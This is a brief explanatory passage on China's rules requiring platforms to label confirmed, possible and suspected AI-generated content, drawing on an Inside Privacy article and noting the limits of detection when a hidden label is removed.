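Under China's rules, platforms must label content that may be AI-generated even if it lacks a mark. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* describes three levels. Content is confirmed as AI-generated if the platform finds a hidden label, possible if only the user declares it, and suspected if other evidence points to AI. If a fraudster removes the hidden label from a video, the platform may still add a warning, but only if its detector recognises the fake.
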